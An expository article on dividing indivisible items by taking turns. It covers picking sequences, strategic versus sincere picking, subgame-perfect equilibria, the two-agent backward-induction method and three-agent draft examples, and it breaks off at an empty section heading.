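# Taking turns to divide indivisible items: picking sequences, their subgame-perfect equilibria and competitive equilibrium

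## Taking turns as a game

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who value them differently. This is harder when the things lose their value if split, like a painting, a place on a university course or a government ministry. People often divide such items by taking turns. One person picks an item, another picks from what remains, and so on until nothing is left. A *picking sequence* is a list of who picks at each turn, with one name per item. Game theorists call the people on the list agents, though an agent can also be a team or a political party.

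Heirs often divide an estate this way. Huff lists it among the usual methods for dividing household belongings, with lots drawn to set the order, in *Transferring Cherished Possessions*, a guide from the University of Kentucky's extension service. Some families reverse the order in each round so that whoever went first does not keep that advantage throughout, as an estate lawyer explains in Next Avenue's *A Clever Way to Divvy Up Items After a Parent's Death*. North American sports leagues use the same kind of draft to assign new players to teams. In *Equilibria of Round-Robin*, Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas (2026) estimate that the contracts at stake in the basketball draft are worth 100 million dollars, a figure they call very conservative. Parties in Northern Ireland and Denmark take turns choosing cabinet ministries.

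Taking turns is appealing partly because whoever runs the procedure doesn't need to know what the agents want. In *A General Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2011), Bouveret and Lang studied a central authority that knows nothing about the agents' preferences and chooses only the order of turns. But the agents often know a lot about one another. Siblings remember who always loved the clock, and a coalition party can guess which ministries its partners want. An agent with such knowledge can sometimes do better by not taking her favourite item first, so taking turns becomes a game in the mathematical sense, where each agent's best pick depends on what the others will do. One can then ask whether the outcome is fair, and whether it coincides with a competitive equilibrium, the allocation that a market with prices would give.

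A small example from Goldberg and colleagues illustrates most of the ideas. Alice and Bob have inherited three heirlooms, say a clock (x), a painting (y) and a ring (z). Alice picks first, Bob picks second, and Alice takes what remains, so the picking sequence is ABA. They value the heirlooms as follows.

| | x (clock) | y (painting) | z (ring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 2 |

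### Preferences and orders

A set of items is a *bundle*, and an *allocation* assigns every item to exactly one agent. Most of the theory assumes *additive preferences*, under which the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. For Alice, the clock and the ring together are worth 3 + 1 = 4. Additive preferences are *lexicographic* if each item is worth more than all the lower-ranked items combined. Values of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition because 4 exceeds 2 + 1, but Alice's values don't because 3 only equals 2 + 1.

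Additivity leaves out items that depend on one another. A left shoe is of little use without the right one, to take an example from Walsh (2016), in *Strategic Behaviour when Allocating Indivisible Goods*, while a sports team gains less from a second player in a position it has already filled. Preferences are *submodular* if an item adds less value the more items an agent already holds, which fits the team but not the shoes. *Monotone preferences* cover both cases: an agent prefers a bundle to any part of it, and the theory assumes nothing else. (Many papers also let the agent be indifferent between the two.)

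The order of turns can greatly affect how much each agent gets. Suppose that Alice and Bob divide four items which both value at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that each always takes the best item left. Under AABB, Alice gets 7 and Bob gets 3. Under ABAB, the totals are 6 and 4. Under ABBA, each gets 5, because Bob's two turns in the middle make up for Alice's first pick. ABAB is a *round-robin* sequence, which repeats the same order of agents every round, and ABBA is a *snake order*, which reverses the order each round.

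Round-robin and snake order both belong to the larger class of *recursively balanced sequences*. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*, define these as sequences in which every agent picks exactly once per round, except that some agents may miss the last round. The order may change between rounds. With a third agent, Carol, ABCBAC is recursively balanced although it is neither round-robin nor snake order. AABB is not recursively balanced, because Alice picks twice before Bob picks at all. The heirs' ABA is round-robin with a last round that stops after Alice.

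An agent picks *sincerely* if she takes her most preferred remaining item at every turn. *Strategic Behavior when Allocating Indivisible Goods Sequentially* (Kalinowski, Narodytska and colleagues, 2013) treats an agent's consecutive turns as a single move, so in the sequence ABBA, Bob still picks sincerely if he takes his two favorite remaining items in either order.

### Efficiency and fairness

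An allocation is *Pareto-efficient* if no other allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off. Giving Alice the painting and Bob the clock and the ring is not Pareto-efficient, because if they swap the painting for the clock, the value of Alice's share rises from 2 to 3 and Bob's from 3 to 5. An efficient allocation can still be very unequal. For example, giving Alice all three heirlooms is Pareto-efficient, since any change would take something from her.

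Fairness therefore needs its own criteria. An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent values another's bundle more than her own, and *proportional* if each of the n agents receives at least 1/n of the total value by her own valuation. With additive preferences, every envy-free allocation is also proportional. Sometimes no allocation meets either criterion, for example when two agents both want a single item. According to the survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, deciding whether an envy-free or a proportional allocation exists is NP-complete, so no known method settles every large case quickly.

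Researchers have therefore settled for weaker criteria. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, illustrates them with an example in which Alice and Bob divide two 1-dollar coins and a 5-dollar note without being able to make change. Whoever doesn't get the note will envy the other.

An allocation is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) if, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single item from the envied bundle ends the envy. Formally, if vᵢ(S) is agent i's value for bundle S and Aᵢ is the bundle she receives, then for every other agent j with a non-empty bundle, vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ ∖ {g}) for some item g in Aⱼ. If Alice receives one coin and Bob receives the other coin and the note, she envies him, but the division is EF1 because without the note he would have one dollar, as she does.

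An allocation is *proportional up to one good* (PROP1) if each agent would reach a 1/n share of the total value with at most one more item. This condition is weak enough to hold even when Bob takes all seven dollars, because Alice's half share is 3.50 and the five-dollar note alone would take her above it. That division is not EF1, because Bob would still have two dollars without the note, while Alice has nothing. For additive preferences and items of non-negative value, every EF1 allocation is PROP1, and the example shows that the converse fails.

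An agent's *maximin share* is the most she can guarantee herself if she divides the items into n parts and receives the worst one. Alice would put the note in one part and the two coins in the other, so her maximin share is 2 dollars. The division that leaves her with a single coin gives her less than this, even though it is EF1. With more than two agents, sometimes no allocation gives every agent her maximin share, a result that the 2022 survey attributes to Kurokawa and colleagues.

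### Solving the order ABA

Suppose that in the heirloom example Alice and Bob now know each other's values and see every pick. Walsh notes that this may be unrealistic, but it is the standard starting point. If both pick sincerely, Alice takes the clock, Bob takes the painting, and Alice gets the ring. She ends with a total value of 4 and he ends with 3.

Alice can do better by taking the painting first. The clock is Bob's least favourite item, so she can safely leave it until her next turn. Bob then has to choose between the ring, worth 2 to him, and the clock, worth 1. He takes the ring, Alice takes the clock, and her bundle is worth 2 + 3 = 5.

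*Backward induction* turns this reasoning into a procedure by solving the game from its last move to its first. The *game tree* has a branch for each possible course of play, and this game has six.

| Alice's first pick | Bob's pick | Alice's last item | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | z | 4 | 3 |
| x | z | y | 5 | 2 |
| y | x | z | 3 | 1 |
| y | z | x | 5 | 2 |
| z | x | y | 3 | 1 |
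| z | y | x | 4 | 3 |

Alice has no choice on her last turn, because only one item remains. On the turn before, Bob compares two rows of the table. If Alice opened with x, he takes y, which gives him 3 rather than 2. If she opened with y, he takes z, for 2 rather than 1. If she opened with z, he takes y, for 3 rather than 1. Alice can foresee these replies, so opening with x, y and z would give her 4, 5 and 4 respectively, and she opens with y.

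Alice gains at Bob's expense. Sincere picking led to an envy-free allocation, in which Bob valued his painting at 3 and Alice's clock and ring at 3 together. Now he gets only the ring, which he values at 2, while he values Alice's painting and clock at 4. The allocation is still EF1, because Bob would not envy Alice if the painting were removed from her bundle. But he no longer gets his maximin share, which is 3 (the painting in one part, the clock and the ring in the other).

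Walsh gives a football example of the same manoeuvre. Two captains take turns to pick players, and the captain who picks first most wants the top scorer. The rival captain has fallen out with the scorer and would start with the best goalkeeper. So the first captain picks the goalkeeper first and still gets the scorer in the next round.

A procedure is *strategy-proof* if no agent can gain by misreporting her preferences or, here, by picking insincerely. The heirs' case shows that taking turns is not strategy-proof in general. An agent can gain by picking insincerely only if she has to wait between turns, because only then does it matter to her which items will be left when she picks again. Under AABB neither agent waits between turns, so Alice takes her two favourites and Bob takes the two items left.

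A player may also pick insincerely only to protect what she would get if everyone picked sincerely. Kalinowski and colleagues give an example with four items and the order ABAB. Alice ranks the items a, b, c, d from best to worst, and Bob ranks them d, b, c, a. If both pick sincerely, Alice gets a and b, and Bob gets d and c. But if Alice opens with a, Bob can take b, knowing that she prefers c to d and will leave him d, his favourite. Alice would then get only a and c. She prevents this by opening with b. Bob ranks a last and will not take it, so she can pick it next, and the final allocation is the same as under sincere picking.

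### A threat that Bob would not carry out

The solution of the heirs' game gives each agent a *strategy*, which is a plan with a pick for every situation in which the agent might have to move. Bob's strategy has to cover all three of Alice's possible first picks, including the two she does not choose.

A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a set of non-random strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Goldberg and colleagues point out a rather odd one in the heirs' game. Suppose both agents plan always to take the alphabetically first remaining item. Alice takes x, Bob takes y, and Alice takes z. Bob cannot improve on y, his favourite. Alice cannot improve either, because if she opened with y or z, Bob's plan would have him take x, and she would end with a value of 3 instead of 4. The two plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, with the same allocation as sincere picking.

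This equilibrium depends on Bob's threat to take the clock (x) if Alice opens with the painting (y), but Alice has no reason to believe the threat. Once the painting is gone, Bob would have to give up the ring, worth 2 to him, for the clock, worth 1. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not exclude the threat, because it requires only that no agent can increase their final payoff by changing their own plan, and Bob never has to act on this part of his plan.

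A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* (SPE) gives every agent a plan that is a best response from every point of the game, including points that the agents never reach. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in work published in 1965 and 1975, for which he received the Nobel prize in economics in 1994. The University of Bonn's biographical page, *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten*, presents the exclusion of threats that are not credible as central to the achievement.

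In the heirs' game, Alice has three possible openings and Bob has two replies to each. Bob therefore has 2³ = 8 plans, which makes 3 × 8 = 24 pairs of plans. Seven of these pairs are Nash equilibria, but only one is an SPE. In it, Alice opens with y, and Bob would answer x with y, y with z, and z with y.

Every finite game in which the players move one at a time and see all earlier moves has at least one SPE, which can be found by backward induction. At each final decision the player has finitely many options, so at least one of them is best. Fixing a best choice at each of these decisions leaves a shorter game, and the same argument can be repeated back to the first move. There may be several equilibria if a player is indifferent between options. Backward induction is hard to carry out in practice because m items can be picked in m! different orders, which is 24 for four items and more than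 3.6 million for ten. However, a much faster method exists for two agents with additive preferences.

### Rankings submitted in advance

All of this describes *turn-by-turn play*, in which each agent sees all earlier picks before choosing. In *advance-ranking play*, the agents submit complete rankings at the same time, and a central office then picks for them. Harvard Business School allocates courses this way, according to *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh, 2017).

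The change makes Bob's threat to take the clock credible, because he cannot back down after submitting his ranking. If he submits the ranking x, y, z, the office will take the clock for him whenever it is available at his turn, whether or not he would want it by then. Alice's best reply is to rank the clock first. She receives the clock and the ring, worth 4, and Bob gets his painting. Neither can gain by submitting a different ranking, so the rankings are a pure Nash equilibrium of the advance-ranking game.

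## Solving the game between two agents, 1971 to 2013

In *A Class of Sequential Games*, Kohler and Chandrasekaran (1971) gave a fast way to find the equilibrium when two players choose objects from a collection in strict alternation, as in ABAB. Their practical case was the draft of professional football players. In 2013 Kalinowski and colleagues proved that the same method works for two agents with additive preferences under any picking sequence.

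The method goes through the turns from last to first. At each turn, it assigns the picking agent the unassigned item that the *other* agent likes least. Taken in the original turn order, these assignments are the picks made in an SPE.

The heirs' order was ABA, and Bob ranked the painting first, the ring second and the clock last. The last turn is Alice's, so she gets the clock, Bob's least favourite. The middle turn is Bob's, so he gets the ring, which Alice likes less than the painting. That leaves the painting for Alice's first turn. Backward induction gave the same result.

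The method works because an agent can safely leave some items until later. Suppose Alice has the last turn. Bob will not take his least favourite item, because at least one item must remain for Alice at the end and so he always has another to choose. She can therefore leave that item until last and spend her earlier turns on things that Bob might take. Both agents can foresee this, so they can set aside the item and the last turn, then apply the same reasoning to the remaining game, which has one turn fewer. Levine and Stange (2011) advise, "Eat your opponent's least favourite morsel on your own last move," in *How to Make the Most of a Shared Meal*, which imagines two friends eating from a common platter in an Ethiopian restaurant.

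This is only an intuition, because the proof must still rule out any strategic reason for Bob to take an item he dislikes.

### Two examples with four items

Suppose Alice and Bob pick in the order ABAB. Alice ranks the items a, b, c, d from best to worst, and Bob ranks them b, c, d, a. If both pick sincerely, Alice takes a, Bob takes b, Alice takes c and Bob gets d.

| Turn | Agent | Unassigned items | Item received | Reason |
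|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bob | a, b, c, d | d | Alice likes it least |
| 3 | Alice | a, b, c | a | Bob likes it least |
| 2 | Bob | b, c | c | Alice prefers b |
| 1 | Alice | b | b | only item left |

So Alice opens with b, Bob takes c, Alice takes a and Bob gets d. Sincere picking would have given Alice a and c and Bob b and d, but now Alice ends with a and b and Bob with c and d.

Neither agent can gain by deviating. Alice already gets her two favourite items, and Bob, who first picks after b has gone, gets his two favourites of the remaining three. An SPE also needs a best response from Bob to each opening that Alice avoids, which can be found by running the method on the remaining items. If she opened with a, c or d, he would take b. She would then end with a and c if she had opened with a or c, and with a and d if she had opened with d.

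The snake order ABBA would not protect Bob here. Kalinowski and colleagues solved it for these rankings in *Strategic Behavior in a Decentralized Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods*, an earlier version of the same work. Under sincere picking, Bob would get b and c, his two favourites, and Alice would get a and d. But in equilibrium Alice again opens with b, and a is still available for her last pick. If both agents value their items at 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference, strategic picking raises Alice's total from 5 to 7 and lowers Bob's from 7 to 5.

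Strategic play can also produce the same allocation as sincere play. In the ABAB example where Alice opens with b only to protect herself, Bob ranks the items d, b, c, a. The backward run assigns d to Bob, a to Alice, c to Bob and b to Alice, which matches the sincere allocation. A sincere Bob with this ranking would pick d first, so Alice would get b anyway. In the example where Bob ranks b first, he would take it on his first turn, so Alice gets it only by picking it before him.

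If the method is read forwards, the Bob who loves d takes c first and d second, whereas Kalinowski and colleagues describe him as taking d first. Both orders are equilibrium play because Alice takes a in between either way. The equilibrium determines who gets each item, but not necessarily the order in which the items are picked.

### Why no other opening does better

Kalinowski and colleagues prove the result by induction on the number of items. With one item, there is nothing to decide. Now suppose there are m items, Alice picks first, and the method is correct for every game with fewer than m items. After her first pick, fewer than m items remain, so the assumption determines how play continues. They then have to show that Alice cannot gain by first picking some item z other than the one the method gives her for that turn.

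In the first case, the backward run does not assign z at its first step. The assignments it makes before reaching z are the same whether or not Alice has already taken z, because nobody was due to receive z yet. Removing those items and their turns leaves a smaller game in which Alice can open with z or with the method's choice, and by assumption z is no better than the method's choice in that game.

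Now suppose that the run assigns z at its first step, for the last turn of the game. If that turn is Alice's, z is Bob's least favourite item. Alice would end up with both z and Bob's second-least favourite whichever of the two she opened with, and the argument for the smaller game already covers opening with the second-least favourite. If the last turn is Bob's, z is Alice's least favourite item. Had she opened with her second-least favourite, Bob would have received z at the end and everything else would have gone as before, so opening with z is strictly worse for her.

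Levine and Stange give a different proof for strict alternation, which treats the backward run as crossing items off. At each of Bob's turns, the lowest remaining item in Alice's ranking goes to Bob. Alice gets the rest, so she wants his turns to remove items as low in her ranking as possible. By the central lemma, if an item is missing from the start, each step removes an item at least as high in the relevant ranking as it would have otherwise. An unusual opening therefore cannot help Alice. In the ABAB example where Bob ranks b first, she loses d and c to him. If she opened with a, she would lose d and b.

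To prove the lemma, suppose it fails, and take the earliest step where the run with the missing item removes a lower item than the full run does. The full run must have removed that lower item at an earlier step. The item was still available in the other run at that earlier step, but the rule selected a different one, which must have been even lower. So the lemma had already failed at that step, which contradicts the choice of the earliest failure.

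Neither argument explains very directly why each agent should receive what the *other* one dislikes. Levine, Sheffield and Stange (2012), in *A Duality Principle for Selection Games*, offer an explanation with two stereotyped dinner guests. The lout always takes his favourite remaining item, while the knight puts the other guests' enjoyment before his own. They prove that knights divide the food the same way as louts who take turns in the reverse order.

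The theorem applies to two selfish agents, Alice and Bob, if each is given the reverse of the other's ranking. Every item goes to one of the two, so Alice does well exactly when Bob ends up with items that she ranks low. She therefore plays like a knight helping a Bob whose ranking is the reverse of hers, and Bob plays the same way towards her. By the theorem, louts can replace the knights if the order of turns is reversed. Alice, now a lout with the reverse of Bob's ranking, takes the remaining item that Bob likes least on each of her turns.

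The proof of the theorem swaps neighbouring turns. If a knight moves just before a lout and only louts follow, moving first gives the knight one extra option, taking the lout's favourite item, which a knight never wants to do. The two can therefore swap places without affecting the division. Repeated swaps move the knight to the end of the order, where he takes his favourite remaining item, as a lout would. The same argument then applies to the knight before him, and so on. The proof doesn't require alternating turns, so the theorem, in a manuscript dated February 2012, also yields the two-agent result for every picking sequence.

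### Why rankings are enough

The method needs only one assignment per item, so 20 items take 20 assignments, whereas backward induction would have to search about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders of picking. Kalinowski and colleagues therefore describe the running time as linear in the number of items. Levine and Stange give it as order n log n for n items because they include the time to sort each agent's values into a ranking. Without such a method, even small cases are easy to get wrong. Dawson (1999), in *Using Graphs to Analyze Sports Drafts*, recalls solving an example of a two-team draft incorrectly in a manuscript and then finding that the referee's alternative solution was also wrong.

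The method uses only the two rankings. It makes no difference whether Alice values a at 4 or at 400, as long as a stays at the top of her list. Values need not be additive either. Levine and Stange point out that their proof holds for any payoff that rises with the value of each item received and treats all the items alike. The assumption of mutual knowledge is also less demanding, because Alice has to know how Bob ranks the items but not how much he values them. Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes*, considers such knowledge quite plausible among parties that divide cabinet ministries. With three agents, however, the equilibrium can depend on the actual values, and with two it becomes hard to compute if one agent has submodular preferences.

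If neither agent values two items equally, every SPE leads to the same allocation. This holds even though an agent who ranks all the items strictly can still be indifferent between bundles. If a, b, c and d are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, a and d together are worth as much as b and c. Such ties don't affect the result because the lemma compares bundles item by item. If a different opening changes what Alice gets, the items in her new bundle can be paired with those in the old one so that none is better than its partner and at least one is worse, which makes her total lower.

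Whatever the rankings are, the agent who moves first always gets her favourite item, though not necessarily on her first turn. Levine and Stange leave this as an exercise, and the backward run proves it quickly. Suppose Alice moves first. At each of Bob's turns in the backward run, at least two items are unassigned, since one must be left for Alice's first turn. Bob receives whichever of them Alice likes least, so he never receives her favourite.

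Hopkins and Jones (2009), in *Bruhat Orders and the Sequential Selection of Indivisible Items*, took this kind of analysis further for strict alternation, in work that Levine and Stange summarise. When the number of items is even, the agent who moves first gets at most one of her three least favourite items, at most two of her five least favourite, and so on. With 2k items, the number of different bundles she can end up with is

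Cₖ = (2k)! / (k! (k + 1)!),

which is the kth Catalan number, from a sequence that appears in many counting problems. For the agent who moves second, the number is Cₖ₊₁. With four items there are six conceivable pairs. Alice can end up with only two of them, a and b or a and c. Bob can end up with any of the six except his two least favourite items. With ten items, 252 bundles of five are conceivable, of which 42 are possible for Alice and 132 for Bob.

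Hopkins and Jones also examined how much an agent benefits from an opponent with different tastes. Suppose one possible opponent disagrees with Alice about certain pairs of items, and another disagrees with her about all of those pairs and some more. Alice does at least as well against the second opponent, item by item. A similar result holds for Bob. Identical rankings are therefore the worst case for both agents, since they contain no disagreements. In the ABAB game, identical rankings would give Alice a and c, while either of the two Bobs above lets her have a and b. Bruhat orders, which appear in the chapter's title, are a way of comparing rankings by such disagreements.

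### Efficiency and the value of an early turn

Brams and Kaplan's *Dividing the indivisible* (2004), prompted by the choice of ten ministries in Northern Ireland, identifies two risks in strategic picking. The parties may end up with an allocation that is worse for all of them than some alternative, and a party may lose by choosing earlier. With two agents, neither can happen if one compares bundles item by item. One bundle is then better than another of the same size only if their items can be paired so that each item in the first is at least as good as its counterpart and at least one is better.

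Levine and Stange credit the efficiency result to Brams and Straffin, who published it in 1979. The reversal gives a short argument for it, using a mirror game in which the turns run backwards and the agents swap rankings and turn them upside down. Sincere picking in the mirror game produces the equilibrium allocation of the real game. Whatever improves Bob's bundle in the mirror game also improves Alice's in the real one, because he has taken items she ranks lower. It is therefore enough to show that sincere picking is efficient item by item. Any alternative that harms nobody must leave the first picker her favourite item, since she has nothing better to exchange it for. It must then leave the next picker the best remaining item, and so on, so it ends up being the same allocation.

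The mirror game also shows why moving to an earlier turn cannot hurt an agent. If Alice moves up one place in the real order, Bob moves up one place in the mirror order, where both pick sincerely. If they want different items at that point, nothing changes. If they want the same item, Bob now gets it, and his final bundle changes only by having one item replaced with a better one. Bob therefore gains in the mirror game, so Alice gains in the real one. The same argument applies when Bob moves up in the real order. Where Bob ranks the items b, c, d, a, the order ABAB gives him c and d. If he swaps his first turn with Alice's, making the order BAAB, he gets b and d.

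Efficiency can fail when values are added up. Levine and Stange looked at games in which each agent values the items at 1, 2, 3 and so on, in some order. The smallest failures have six items, and one of them, with the picking order ABABAB, follows.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In equilibrium Alice gets a, b and e, worth 13 to her, and Bob gets c, d and f, worth 11 to him. If both picked sincerely, Alice would get a, c and d, also worth 13, and Bob would get b, f and e, worth 12. The item-by-item comparison does not show this improvement because Alice exchanges b for a worse item and e for a better one. If she valued b at 4.9 instead of 5, her ranking and the equilibrium would stay the same, and sincere picking would make both agents strictly better off, though they would still have no reason to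 trust each other to pick sincerely.

Avoiding the other six-item failure would require even more trust, because Alice would have to leave Bob the item that both like best and rely on him to return the favour later. Such failures seem to be uncommon and small, at least with values of this kind. Among 10,000 randomly generated games with 16 items, Levine and Stange found 672 whose equilibrium was not Pareto-efficient. Both agents could have been strictly better off in only 241 of these. No alternative raised either agent's total by as much as 8 percent.

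An efficient outcome can still have a lower combined value than sincere picking would have given, so Kalinowski and colleagues also compared the combined values by computer, for up to eight items and with all rankings equally likely. With evenly spaced values and alternating turns, strategic picking raises the combined value in some cases and lowers it in others. The gains and losses cancel exactly, because each gain over sincere picking is matched by an equal loss in the mirror game. This symmetry disappears with lexicographic values, and strategic picking then lowers the combined value by up to 5 percent on average.

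### Rivals and friends

All this assumes that each agent cares only about her own items. A football captain also wants the other team to be weak. Kalinowski and colleagues report that Kohler and Chandrasekaran solved the game for such agents too, where each maximizes her own total minus the opponent's. Both agents should then always take the remaining item with the largest *sum* of the two values, because an item Alice takes adds its value to her total and keeps Bob's value for it out of his. Each item is therefore worth the same to both agents, so they have no reason to delay a pick. Kalinowski and colleagues also extended this rule from strict alternation to every picking sequence.

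Rivalry would change Bob's choice in the heirs' game. The clock is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the painting 2 and 3, and the ring 1 and 2, so the sums are 4, 5 and 3. Alice still opens with the painting, but Bob now carries out the threat to take the clock, which he would not do if he were selfish, because he likes the ring better. Taking the ring would leave him 3 behind Alice, with 2 against her 5, while taking the clock leaves him only 2 behind, with 1 against her 3.

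Levine and Stange found that a simple change of values also covers the cases between rivalry and friendship. Suppose that Alice gives Bob's enjoyment a weight of w relative to her own. She should then act like a selfish agent for whom each item is worth her own value minus w times Bob's. Rivalry corresponds to w = −1, where each item is worth the sum of the two values, and selfishness to w = 0. If w = 1, Alice cares as much about Bob's total as about her own, and she aims for the items whose value to her most exceeds their value to him. Once both agents have adjusted their values, the same backward run gives the equilibrium.

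## What changes with three or more agents, 1979 to 2026

The two-agent method relies on every item Alice leaves going to Bob. Once Carol joins them, an item Alice leaves may go to either Bob or Carol, and Bob's best pick depends on what he expects Carol to do. Brams and Straffin explored the consequences in *Prisoners' Dilemma and Professional Sports Drafts* (1979). *Optimal Drafting in Professional Sports* (Austin, 2015), a student paper from the University of Washington, works through their main example.

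Alice, Bob and Carol manage three teams that draft six athletes, a to f, in the order ABCABC. They know one another's rankings and make no deals.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | a | b | c | d | e | f |
| Bob | e | f | b | a | d | c |
| Carol | c | f | e | d | a | b |

If all three pick sincerely, Alice takes a, Bob takes e and Carol takes c. In the second round Alice takes b, Bob takes f and Carol is left with d. Alice and Bob each get their two favourites, but Carol gets only her first and fourth choices.

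Nobody has a later turn to plan for in the second round, so everyone picks sincerely then, and any manoeuvring happens in the first. If Alice and Bob open with a and e, Carol can take f and leave c for later, because Alice prefers b to c and Bob ranks c last. Alice then takes b, Bob is left with d, and Carol gets c, which gives her her two favourites at Bob's expense.

Bob can anticipate this. Opening with f doesn't help him, because Carol would take e instead and he would end up with f and d. He does better by opening with b. Alice's favourite among the remaining athletes is then c, so Carol can no longer leave c for later. Carol takes c, Alice takes d, Bob gets e after all, and Carol gets f.

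Now Alice is the one who loses out, with only a and d. She can avoid this by opening with c, her third choice. Bob takes e, Carol takes f, and Alice can still take a on her second turn. Bob then takes b and Carol gets d. Opening with b would not protect Alice, because Bob would reply with a, leaving her with b and d.

The table shows these steps. The totals assume that each manager values the athletes at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, from most to least preferred.

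| First-round picks | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, e, c (all sincere) | a, b: 11 | e, f: 11 | c, d: 9 |
| a, e, f (Carol manoeuvres) | a, b: 11 | e, d: 8 | f, c: 11 |
| a, b, c (Bob anticipates Carol) | a, d: 9 | b, e: 10 | c, f: 11 |
| c, e, f (Alice anticipates both) | c, a: 10 | e, b: 10 | f, d: 8 |

The last row is the SPE allocation. All three managers are worse off in it than under sincere picking, whatever exact values they place on the items, because Alice gets c instead of b, Bob gets b instead of f, and Carol gets f instead of c. Sincere picking is always efficient in this item-by-item sense with two or three agents, but strategic play is always efficient only with two.

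### How far the draft resembles a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. In Austin's version, each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of one.

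Sincere picking corresponds to staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma. All three managers would prefer that everyone picked sincerely, but they cannot rely on one another to do it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners could gain by deviating alone. Here only Carol could, because Alice and Bob already get their two favourites when everyone is sincere. Bob picks insincerely to protect himself from Carol, and Alice does so to protect herself from Bob.

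Carol would therefore benefit if she could bind herself to picking sincerely. Alice and Bob could then safely do the same, and Carol would get c and d instead of f and d. A promise alone isn't credible, because once a and e are gone she does better by taking f. Bob's threat to take the clock in the heirs' game failed for the same reason.

The managers could also repair the damage afterwards with a three-way trade that Austin describes, in which b goes to Alice, f to Bob and c to Carol. This restores the sincere allocation. But if they expected to trade, they would have a new reason to pick insincerely, since an athlete whom a rival wants is useful in bargaining. In the example, the managers are assumed to make no deals, so this reason doesn't arise. The example proves that strategic picking can hurt everyone, but doesn't show how often it does.

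### When an earlier turn hurts

Alice would do better in this draft if she picked last in each round. Austin reports that under BCABCA, strategic play leads to the same allocation as sincere play, so Alice gets a and b. When she picked first, she got a and c.

The later turn helps Alice because Carol can no longer gain by taking f first and c later. Suppose Bob opens with e and Carol again takes f, hoping to get c later. If Alice then took a, Bob would take b before she could pick again, so she takes c instead and gets a at the end. Carol would end up with f and d. She does better to take c at once, so Bob doesn't need to guard against her taking f first.

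Brams and Kaplan call this problem *non-monotonicity*. It is awkward for a procedure that rewards larger parties with earlier turns, as Northern Ireland's does, because picking earlier can leave a party worse off when the parties pick strategically. *Divisor Methods for Sequential Portfolio Allocation in Multi-Party Executive Bodies* (O'Leary, Grofman and Elklit, 2005) describes how the parties there shared out ten ministries in November 1999, with turns determined by the number of seats each held in the assembly. The Ulster Unionist Party, with 27 seats, had the first, fifth and eighth picks, while Sinn Féin, with 18, had the fourth and ninth.

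In a summary for the workshop report *Analysis and Design of Electoral Systems*, Brams (2004) states that whether an earlier turn hurts an agent is independent of whether the resulting allocation is inefficient. Changing two neighbouring turns in the athletes' draft can also illustrate this.

| Order | Picks in equilibrium | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCAABC | b, c, a, d, e, f | a, d | b, e | c, f |
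| BCABAC | e, c, a, f, b, d | a, b | e, f | c, d |

Alice does better in the lower row, where her second turn is fifth, than in the upper row, where it is fourth. Both allocations are still Pareto-efficient. In the upper row, Carol has her two favourites, and Bob has his two favourites among the other four athletes. In the lower row, Alice and Bob each have their two favourites.

Carol's options again explain the difference. Under BCAABC, if Bob opened with e, Carol could take f. Alice would then take a and b, and Bob would take d because he prefers it to c, leaving c for Carol. Bob prevents this by opening with b, so Alice can't have it. Under BCABAC, Bob picks between Alice's two turns. If Carol took f, Bob would take b and Alice would take c, so Carol has to take c on her first turn. Bob can therefore open with e and take f later, which leaves b for Alice.

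An earlier turn never hurts anyone if all the agents pick sincerely, as Brams notes.

### When rankings no longer settle the outcome

With three agents, the rankings alone don't always determine the equilibrium allocation, as they do in the athletes' draft. Kalinowski and colleagues give an example with four items and the order ABCA, which they write as 1231. Alice and Carol both rank the items a, b, c, d, and Bob ranks them c, d, a, b.

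Bob and Carol have one turn each, so each takes their favorite remaining item. Alice can work out what would follow from each of her possible first picks.

| Alice opens with | Bob takes | Carol takes | Alice's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | b | a, d |
| b | c | a | b, d |
| c | d | a | c, b |
| d | c | a | d, b |

Opening with b or d is a mistake, because b and d together are worse than either a and d or b and c. We can't tell from the rankings whether Alice prefers a and d, her first and fourth choices, or b and c, her second and third.

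If Alice values items a, b, c and d at 3, 2, 1 and 0, then a and d together are worth 3 to her, as are b and c, and there are two equilibria. If those values are squared to 9, 4, 1 and 0, a and d are worth 9 and b and c are worth 5, so she should open with a. If we take square roots instead, a and d are worth about 1.73 and b and c about 2.41, so she should open with c. She ranks the four items in the same order in all three cases.

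With two agents, Alice always has an opening that does at least as well, item by item, as any other. Here she faces a trade-off, because her opening changes which item Bob takes. If she takes a, Bob takes c and Carol takes b, so Alice ends up with a and d. If she takes c, Bob takes d and Carol takes a, so Alice ends up with b and c. Bob gets his favourite only if she opens with a, and Carol gets hers only if she opens with c.

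Any method for three or more agents therefore has to take the values into account, as Kalinowski and colleagues point out. The agents may also need to know more about one another. In this game Bob and Carol see Alice's opening before they choose, but an agent who moves before such a choice may have to predict it. A coalition party's partners can guess its ranking of the ministries more easily than whether it would exchange its first and fourth choices for its second and third.

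### Counting the equilibria

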